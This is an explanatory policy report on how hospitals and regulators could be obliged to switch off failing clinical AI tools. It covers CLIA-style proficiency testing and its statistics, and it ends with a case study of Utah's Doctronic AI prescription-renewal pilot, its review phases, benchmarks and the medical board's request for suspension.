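Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. In England, Scotland and Wales, medical device manufacturers have had to meet stricter rules on monitoring their products since June 2025, including deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. The agency can restrict a dangerous device or take it off the market. For other health software in England, NHS standards require both the manufacturer and the organisation using it to appoint a clinical safety officer and keep a log of hazards. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects care providers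 in England, can restrict a hospital's registration if its care is unsafe, whatever the cause. As in the US, no rule sets an error rate at which a hospital must switch off a tool.

### Whether a hospital can fail AI certification

In the US, accreditation could create the missing duty. Most hospitals rely on the Joint Commission or a similar body to show that they qualify for Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, so losing accreditation would threaten much of their income. But the Joint Commission has kept its work on AI separate from its accreditation decisions.

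The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published guidance in 2025 with seven elements, including governance, monitoring, bias assessment and training. They recommend that hospitals regularly validate their tools, check the more dangerous ones more often, and report errors to hospital leaders and vendors. They don't tell hospitals to set a limit for stopping a tool or to decide who can suspend it, and they describe the guidance as an "initial, high-level document".

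CHAI published more detailed playbooks in May 2026, days before the Joint Commission launched its voluntary certification. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that the certification doesn't assess individual tools and is open to organisations that the Joint Commission does not accredit. Ken Grubbs, who runs the Joint Commission's certification operations, told Healthcare Dive that hospitals need an appropriate governance structure but can decide what it looks like. His colleague William Walders said they had dropped a more prescriptive version because the chief operating officer of a small hospital may also repair the boiler.

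It is fair not to require small hospitals to fill seven job titles, but they should still set a stop limit. Even the smallest hospital can write down the error rate at which it will stop using the tool and the name of someone who can turn it off.

Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey health system with 18 hospitals, became the first to earn the certification in July 2026. The process took three weeks, Healthcare Dive reported, though the health system had been using its own governance framework for four years. The reviewers evaluated its processes for monitoring tools, among other things (Hackensack Meridian Health, 2026). The announcement includes no error rates or information on whether the health system has ever withdrawn a tool.

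The Joint Commission can presumably turn down a hospital that applies for its AI certification. In its cyber security programme, the reviewer lists "Requirements for Improvement", the hospital can contest them, and the central office decides within ten days, according to the *Cyber Resilience Readiness Certification Review Process Guide* (2026). If the AI reviews work the same way, a hospital with no monitoring process could fail, but one with an orderly process might well pass while using a dangerous AI scribe, because the reviewers certify the organisation and not its tools.

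A hospital that failed the Joint Commission's certification would lose its fee and face some embarrassment, but it could keep every tool running and keep its ordinary accreditation. The certification would have real force if the Joint Commission also required a stop limit for each high-risk tool and evidence of what the hospital did the last time a tool crossed one, and made both requirements part of ordinary accreditation.

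### How a laboratory loses the right to run a test

US medicine already has a system in which bad results can end an activity. Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), a laboratory needs a federal certificate to test patients' samples. For many common tests, it also has to prove several times a year that it gets the right answers:

1. The laboratory enrols in a proficiency testing programme approved by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare.
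2. Three times a year, the programme sends it samples, usually five for each test. The laboratory doesn't know the correct results.
3. Its usual staff test the samples in the usual way. They may not discuss the results with another laboratory before the deadline.
4. The programme grades the answers. For most tests the pass mark is four out of five, but for blood typing it is five out of five.
5. If the laboratory fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, CMS can impose sanctions. The first time, it may settle for training or technical help, unless patients are in immediate danger, the laboratory has not shown that it is correcting the problem, or it has a poor record.
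6. Otherwise, CMS can bar the laboratory from running that test and stop Medicare payments for it. The laboratory has to pass two rounds in a row before CMS will consider letting it resume.

A laboratory that keeps getting potassium results wrong can lose the right to measure potassium but keep running its other tests. This narrow sanction makes it easier for the regulator to act than if its only choice were to close the laboratory.

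Penalties under CLIA can also apply to individuals. In 2016, CMS revoked the certificate of a California laboratory belonging to the blood-testing company Theranos after inspectors found failings that put patients at risk. CMS also barred the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, from owning or running a laboratory for two years. The case arose from an inspection rather than proficiency tests, but few hospital executives face a comparable risk over an AI tool.

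### What an equivalent for AI would need

| Feature of CLIA | Equivalent for a clinical AI tool | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A certificate the laboratory needs | Permission for each high-risk use | US hospitals need no licence to run most AI tools |
| Unknown samples | New recordings, charts or scans with agreed answers | Vendors could train on old cases, so every round needs fresh ones |
| Testing by the usual staff in the usual way | Cases that pass through the hospital's own installation | Someone has to play recordings in a clinic or insert test patients into the record system |
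| A pass mark for each test | Limits for each use, including missed cases and false alarms | Experts have to agree on what counts as a serious error |
| Power to stop one test | Power to suspend one use | No US agency has it for software that isn't a device |

The sample size would have to change too, because five samples detect only gross incompetence:

| Share of samples the laboratory gets right | Chance of failing one round | Chance of failing at least two rounds out of three |
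|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |
| 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 80% | 26% | 17% |
| 70% | 47% | 46% |

A scribe with serious errors in 2% of its drafts, the example hospital's stop limit, would fail a five-case round about once in 260 attempts. To tell it from a scribe with a 0.5% rate, a programme would need the 460 or so drafts calculated earlier, or about 250 on average with a sequential test. At ten minutes a draft, one hospital's round would take about 40 hours to grade on average, even with the sequential test. Image readers would take less time to grade, because software can compare their marks with the agreed answers. For scribes, testing each version thoroughly once at a central laboratory and using smaller local rounds to find faulty installations would be more practical.

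A proficiency test, like an acceptance test, could not reveal rare faults or show whether clinicians correct the tool's errors, so a hospital would still need its own random sample.

Giving proficiency tests for AI legal force would be harder than working out the statistics. CLIA works because a laboratory can't legally operate or bill Medicare without its certificate. Congress could create a similar certificate for AI, but CMS might achieve some of the same effect by making proficiency tests a condition of taking part in Medicare. Federal hospitals could start sooner, because OMB already requires agencies to discontinue some tools and could add a failed test to the reasons for doing so.

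### Penalties and honest reporting

The strongest objection to these consequences is that people who expect punishment will hide errors. The Joint Commission and CHAI take this view and recommend voluntary, "blinded" reporting, in which an independent organisation shares lessons without identifying the hospital. They argue that this avoids a regulatory burden that could stifle innovation. Lahey Hospital's radiologists reported far more discrepancies once they stopped scoring one another, which partly supports their position.

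Penalties can distort how errors are counted as well as how they are reported. If a vendor owes a refund whenever serious errors exceed 2%, it has a reason to dispute every borderline case. If a hospital could lose permission to use a popular AI scribe, its reviewers might come under pressure to be lenient.

The usual reply is to protect people who report errors and punish those who hide them or fail to act. American aviation has done this for decades. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to a confidential NASA system within ten days can normally avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Similarly, under CLIA, a laboratory that fails its first rounds of testing may only have to undergo training, but one that deliberately sends its test samples to another laboratory can lose its whole certificate for at least a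 year.

US hospitals already have part of this protection. Under a 2005 law, the information they prepare for a patient safety organisation, such as the one ECRI runs, is confidential, and most of it can't be used in court. The law doesn't cover the original medical records, so a patient can still find out what happened to her.

Confidentiality has a cost, though. If nobody outside can see which hospital sent a report, nobody can tell that the same hospital has reported the same fault for six months and left the tool on. A workable rule would therefore treat the report and the response separately:

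| Protected | Penalised |
|---|---|
| A nurse who reports an error, including her own | A manager who deletes or rewrites a finding |
| A hospital that reports many errors | A hospital that crosses its stop limit and neither suspends the tool nor records a reason |
| A vendor that promptly discloses a fault to all its customers | A vendor that knows of a fault and tells nobody |
| A clinical owner who suspends a tool that turns out to be sound | An executive who restarts a tool before it meets the agreed conditions |

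Refunds and suspensions should depend on the random sample, never on the number of incident reports. Software chooses the sample, so a nurse's decision to report an incident does not affect the tool's score. Reviewers could still grade too leniently, but an outside clinician can regrade some of the drafts they graded, and planted errors will show how many they miss.

The penalties in the right-hand column require evidence that someone knew of a problem and when they knew. The hospital's chart shows the date the tool crossed its limit, and the switch-off log shows the date it stopped. An accreditor or regulator could ask for both dates without reading any confidential reports.

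## Applying the tests to a real case: AI prescription renewals in Utah

In Utah, an AI system made by Doctronic decides whether to renew prescriptions for patients with long-term conditions. State licensing rules would normally forbid this, so Utah agreed to set some of them aside for 12 months. The state has published the contract, some results and its letters about the pilot. These are enough to check the pilot against the six conditions for a review that can stop a tool.

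The main document is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. Doctronic, the AI office and the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses doctors, all signed it on October 23 and 24, 2025, although it is titled a draft. The legislature created the AI office in 2024 to run such experiments. The system went live in December, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*, and the state announced it in January 2026.

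### What the system does

A renewal takes four steps:

1. The patient creates an account, proves her identity and photographs an old prescription label or pill bottle.
2. The system looks up her prescriptions in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.
3. It asks about her condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests.
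4. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, it sends a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy. Otherwise it escalates the case, meaning that a doctor decides.

The system may not start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It was originally allowed to renew 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

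There is a reasonable case for trying this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 6, 2026) cites estimates that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the US. Someone who waits weeks for an appointment may run out of tablets, so stopping a good renewal system could also harm patients.

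### Three phases, and an amendment

| Phase | Who checks, under the signed agreement | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, for the first 250 patients | Now 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines |
| 2 | Doctors review every decision afterwards, for the next 1,000 patients | None announced |
| 3 | Doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month | None announced |

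Press accounts of the phases differ. Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The signed agreement didn't include that requirement, but the terms have since changed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which also covers pilots approved in October 2026, confirms that each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and the office's approval.

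After the first 250 renewals, the agreement requires doctors to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* incorrectly reports that doctors check only 10% of cases in this second phase. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, also wrongly goes straight from the first 250 renewals to sampling about 10%.

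The amendment makes the first phase much stronger. Under the old rule, common blood pressure and cholesterol drugs could have made up most of the 250 cases. If anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding, had made up 4% of the cases, doctors would have reviewed only ten anticoagulant renewals. Even if they found no serious errors in those ten, they could rule out only serious error rates above 26%.

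If a group's 250 cases include no serious errors, that rules out a serious-error rate above about 1.2% for that group. This is still modest assurance, because 10,000 renewals at that rate would include 120 serious errors. If all 1,250 cases in the first two phases had no serious errors, that would rule out a rate above 0.24%, but only for all the medicines combined.

These figures assume that the cases are independent and that the system stays the same, but neither is certain. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription, so 250 prescriptions may come from far fewer than 250 people. The agreement also lets Doctronic keep improving the system, and doesn't require the count to start again after an update.

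The third phase has a different weakness because it sets the percentage of renewals that doctors check instead of the number. If the system handled 500 renewals in a month, doctors would check between 25 and 50 of them. Finding no errors in 25 cases would rule out only error rates above 11%, and finding none in 50 would rule out only rates above 6%. The state could fix this by requiring a minimum number of random checks each month.

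### Benchmarks without pass marks

The agreement lists seven benchmarks. Three apply from the first phase: the share of requests that the AI approves, the share of its decisions that doctors agree with, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy without a technical fault. The second phase adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, and the third adds patient satisfaction and speed. The agreement sets no pass mark for any of them.

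Some of the seven benchmarks could never work as safety limits. A system that approved every request would score 100% on the first, and it would probably be fast and popular too. Agreement with doctors is the most useful benchmark, but every disagreement counts the same, whether the doctor wants to see a recent blood test or has spotted a dangerous drug interaction.

The AI office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a pilot "ordinarily" has to meet a numeric agreement rate before it moves to lighter review, and that missing a benchmark stops the advance. The office has put numbers on its later pilots:

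| Pilot | What it renews or prescribes | Agreement with doctors needed to advance |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | About 190 common drugs | No number in the signed agreement |
| Legion Health | Psychiatric drugs for stable patients | Over 98% in the first 250 requests, then over 99% in the next 1,000 |
| Nolla Health | Creams and gels for acne | At least 95%, and no missed "hard stops" |

A hard stop is a fact, such as pregnancy, that means the system must refuse the request or hand it to a doctor. The Legion figures come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's comparison of the two renewal pilots. The maximum is four disagreements in the first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000.

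These pass marks would have been easy to add to Doctronic's agreement, but they only determine whether a pilot may advance. The agreement would also need a stop limit in case a pilot gets worse later, during the sampling phase. The state could use the example hospital's CUSUM chart for this, with a separate chart for each group of medicines. Doctors would first have to agree on what counts as a serious error, such as renewing a drug that another doctor had stopped because of bleeding.

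### The first results

In May 2026 the AI office published results from the first five months, all from the first phase. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* lists complications and the need for new laboratory tests among the reasons for escalation.

Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. Either the first or the second doctor accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. Doctors judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

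The percentages are easier to follow for 100 requests:

| What the AI did | What the doctors thought | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First doctor agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | First doctor wanted more information, second doctor accepted it | 4 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither doctor accepted it | 2 |
| Escalated | Appropriate | 19 |
| Escalated | Overly cautious | 9 |

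Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. That number determines how precise the agreement rate is. If doctors had reviewed 100 recommendations and agreed with 91, the true agreement rate could be from about 84% to 96%. With 1,000 recommendations and the same rate of agreement, the range would be about 89% to 93%.

Disagreement doesn't mean that a patient was in danger. About three months into the pilot, the AI office reported on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that no one had told it of a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements on a published scale of medical risk, and it rated none above "minor-to-moderate". This is mildly reassuring, but the company did the rating itself. The lack of reported incidents is also weak evidence, because Doctronic has to report only the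 harm it learns of, and a patient who bleeds after a renewal may go to a hospital where no one knows about the pilot.

Reducing the overly cautious escalations carries a different risk. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. Doing so might also let through some of the 19 requests that the AI was right to escalate. The AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Any change that makes the system less cautious should send it back to full review.

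### Company doctors and one-sided second opinions

The doctors who produced these figures work for Doctronic, which needs good results to reach the next phase, and they decide what counts as a disagreement. Their judgements may still be right, and they did object to some of the AI's decisions.

The reviewing doctors also judged each renewal using the information that the AI had gathered. If the AI never learned that a patient's kidneys were failing, the doctor might not know either, and both could approve an unsafe renewal. The agreement requires reviewers to assess how well the AI took the patient's history, but it doesn't give them an independent record to compare it with or require them to make their own decision before they see the AI's.

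The 97% figure also depends on second opinions that could raise agreement but not lower it. As Fierce Healthcare describes the procedure, a second doctor saw a recommendation only if the first had asked for more information. If second doctors had also reviewed the 91% that the first doctors accepted, and had wanted more information in 9% of those, both doctors would have accepted only 83% of the recommendations.

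If Doctronic had been given a pass mark, the choice of measure could have determined whether it passed. Its 97% would meet the 95% that Utah now expects of Nolla, but its 91% would not. Neither would meet Legion's 98% pass mark. An agreement therefore has to specify both the pass mark and how to calculate the score. These comparisons don't show that Doctronic's system is worse, because the pilots cover different drugs and may count disagreements differently.

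The state argues that doctors often disagree with one another too. Its slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, say that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree among themselves. This comparison is sensible, but it requires two doctors to separately review the same randomly selected cases. Second opinions on disputed cases aren't enough, because doctors are most likely to differ on those cases. The AI office seems to accept this principle, since its guidance for companies, *Regulatory Relief Process*, calls for public reports that compare disagreement with the AI to a measured rate of disagreement between humans.

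According to the slides, the state has also started an independent evaluation, including outside checks of the data that Doctronic reports. The AI office's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives no findings from it. Outside testers have already tried to make the system misbehave and found vulnerabilities. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely, but that conclusion does not show how often the system makes a wrong decision for an honest patient.

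### The medical board asks for a suspension

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. In its letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also disputed that renewals are routine. A doctor who renews a prescription has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether the patient has side effects and whether a new medicine interacts with the old one. Without that reassessment, the board argued, patients could spend months or years on outdated treatment.

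The state refused the next day, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which the directors of the division and the AI office both signed. They gave several reasons:

- A doctor was still approving every renewal, so the pilot was already operating at the normal standard of care.
- Several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and the state had adopted many of their suggestions.
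- The AI office had "absolute authority" to change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.
- The board's role was advisory.

They also objected that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

The first reason is a good reason not to suspend the pilot that day. While a doctor approves each renewal, the risk to patients is roughly the risk that the doctor overlooks something. But the first reason doesn't address the board's main objection, which also applies to the later phases, when the AI sends renewals to the pharmacy without a doctor's prior approval. The third reason is weaker than it sounds because the benchmark has no pass mark, so the pilot can't clearly miss it.

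The agreement gives the state authority to stop the pilot, because the AI office may end the agreement at any time and for any reason. Doctronic may do the same. The licensing division signed the agreement, but the termination clause does not give it that right, and the medical board is not a party. The office's director can also amend the safety protocol in writing after consulting the division, which could return the pilot to full review without ending it.

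The process for handling breaches is much slower. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the AI office may ask for more reports and a plan to fix the problem. The agreement lapses only if the company can't produce a plan that the office considers adequate. Doctronic's obligations don't include a maximum error rate, so it could get many renewals wrong without clearly being in breach.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported the board's call for a suspension, and the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, wrote that the contract was unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget. She also warned that vendors can make large changes to a tool after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again. The state's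 slides list Mello as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group.

### What the criticism changed

The board didn't get its suspension, but the pilot changed. In its May memorandum, the AI office responded to concerns from members of the medical and pharmacy boards about particular drugs. It recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the pilot's list. It also proposed asking patients about bleeding before every anticoagulant renewal, sending any worrying answer to a doctor, and having patients on some of the riskier drugs see a doctor regularly. The office has since confirmed that it removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache medicine.

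The memorandum is inconsistent about laboratory tests. It defends the drug list partly because the list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. A few pages later, it proposes requiring current laboratory results for four drugs already on the list: two anticoagulants, clopidogrel (which also reduces clotting), and chlorthalidone (a blood pressure drug). Clearly defining an unsafe renewal before launch would probably have exposed this inconsistency.

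The office also considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record. It decided that the company should only encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and note why they refused. It argued that people without a regular doctor would otherwise lose access, and that human prescribers often renew medicines without a full record too. Utah pharmacists, for example, can already dispense an emergency refill on their own authority. Both points are fair, although the office acknowledged that long-term records matter most for chronic diseases, which the pilot covers.

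Relations with the board improved more slowly. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that in June the chair was still asking whether the board had the authority to propose a working group with the AI office. One member reminded colleagues that the discussion had started with how to use AI, not whether to use it. The working group now exists and comments on new proposals before the state approves them. This addresses the board's complaint that it learned of the pilot too late, but the board still can't suspend anything.

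### The October 2026 expansion

In October 2026 the state added three pilots. August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design exercise programmes for women who need pelvic floor therapy. Nolla Health's system goes further than Doctronic's because it can issue a first prescription, though only for acne treatments applied to the skin.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes Nolla's three stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system prescribes alone and a doctor reviews the decisions daily. After that, doctors review a weekly sample. But according to the AI office, two independent doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage.

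Finding no missed hard stops in the first stage's hundred cases would rule out only a miss rate above about 3%. That may be enough for acne creams, which are less dangerous than anticoagulants. Finding none in all 600 cases together could rule out a rate above 0.5%.

The new rules for pilots like Nolla's also come closer to a stop limit. If a patient suffers a severe adverse event, the company has to tell the state within 24 hours, and doctors immediately go back to reviewing every prescription. Nobody has to decide first whether the event justifies a pause. The published agreement with Doctronic has no such rule.

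Outside organisations now have a larger role. Evaluators approved by the AI office must vet new proposals, and independent firms and academic health organisations are supposed to check the records of Nolla's and Expect Fitness's decisions. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on to the state's programme. These arrangements could provide the independence that Doctronic's first results lacked, provided the evaluators choose the cases themselves and publish their findings.

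Federal regulators could in principle stop a pilot too, because Utah can waive only its own rules. But the FDA had signalled it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that it was an open question whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

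Doctronic's original 12 months ended in late October 2026. The agreement allows an extension of up to a year if the AI office approves it. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* doesn't say what it decided. An extension would be a good opportunity to add the pass marks that the first agreement left out.

### Who pays if the state ignores a bad result

If the AI office ended the agreement, Doctronic would lose its protection from state licensing enforcement and could no longer lawfully offer AI renewals in Utah. Injured patients can also sue. In its original terms of service, the company said that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Patients paid $4 per renewal, so the cap would usually have been $200. In May, the AI office proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals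 under the pilot, and the state's slides list an update to the terms among the improvements.

The doctors named on the prescriptions have more protection. Under the agreement, the licensing division won't enforce several professional conduct rules against a Doctronic doctor who serves only as the named prescriber. The AI office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with that clause. State officials face no stated consequence if they leave the pilot running after a bad result.

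### The verdict on each condition

Utah could stop Doctronic's system tomorrow, but the published terms don't include an error rate that would oblige it to.

| Condition | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Errors defined in advance | Not met | The agreement names benchmarks but doesn't define a serious error, and the company graded the disagreements afterwards |
| Enough outputs checked | Met in the first two phases, doubtful in the third | Doctors review every case at first, but a sample of 5% to 10% could be very small |
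| Reviewers free to report | Not yet met | Doctronic's own doctors produced the results, and the state has announced an independent evaluation but no findings |
| A limit that obliges action | Not met | The agreement has no pass mark or stop limit, although the state has set pass marks for later pilots |
| Someone can switch the tool off | Mostly met | The AI office can end the agreement at any time, but the agreement describes no technical means of blocking renewals |
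| Ignoring the result is costly | Partly met | Doctronic risks lawsuits and the loss of its exemption, but officials who ignored a bad result would face no stated penalty |
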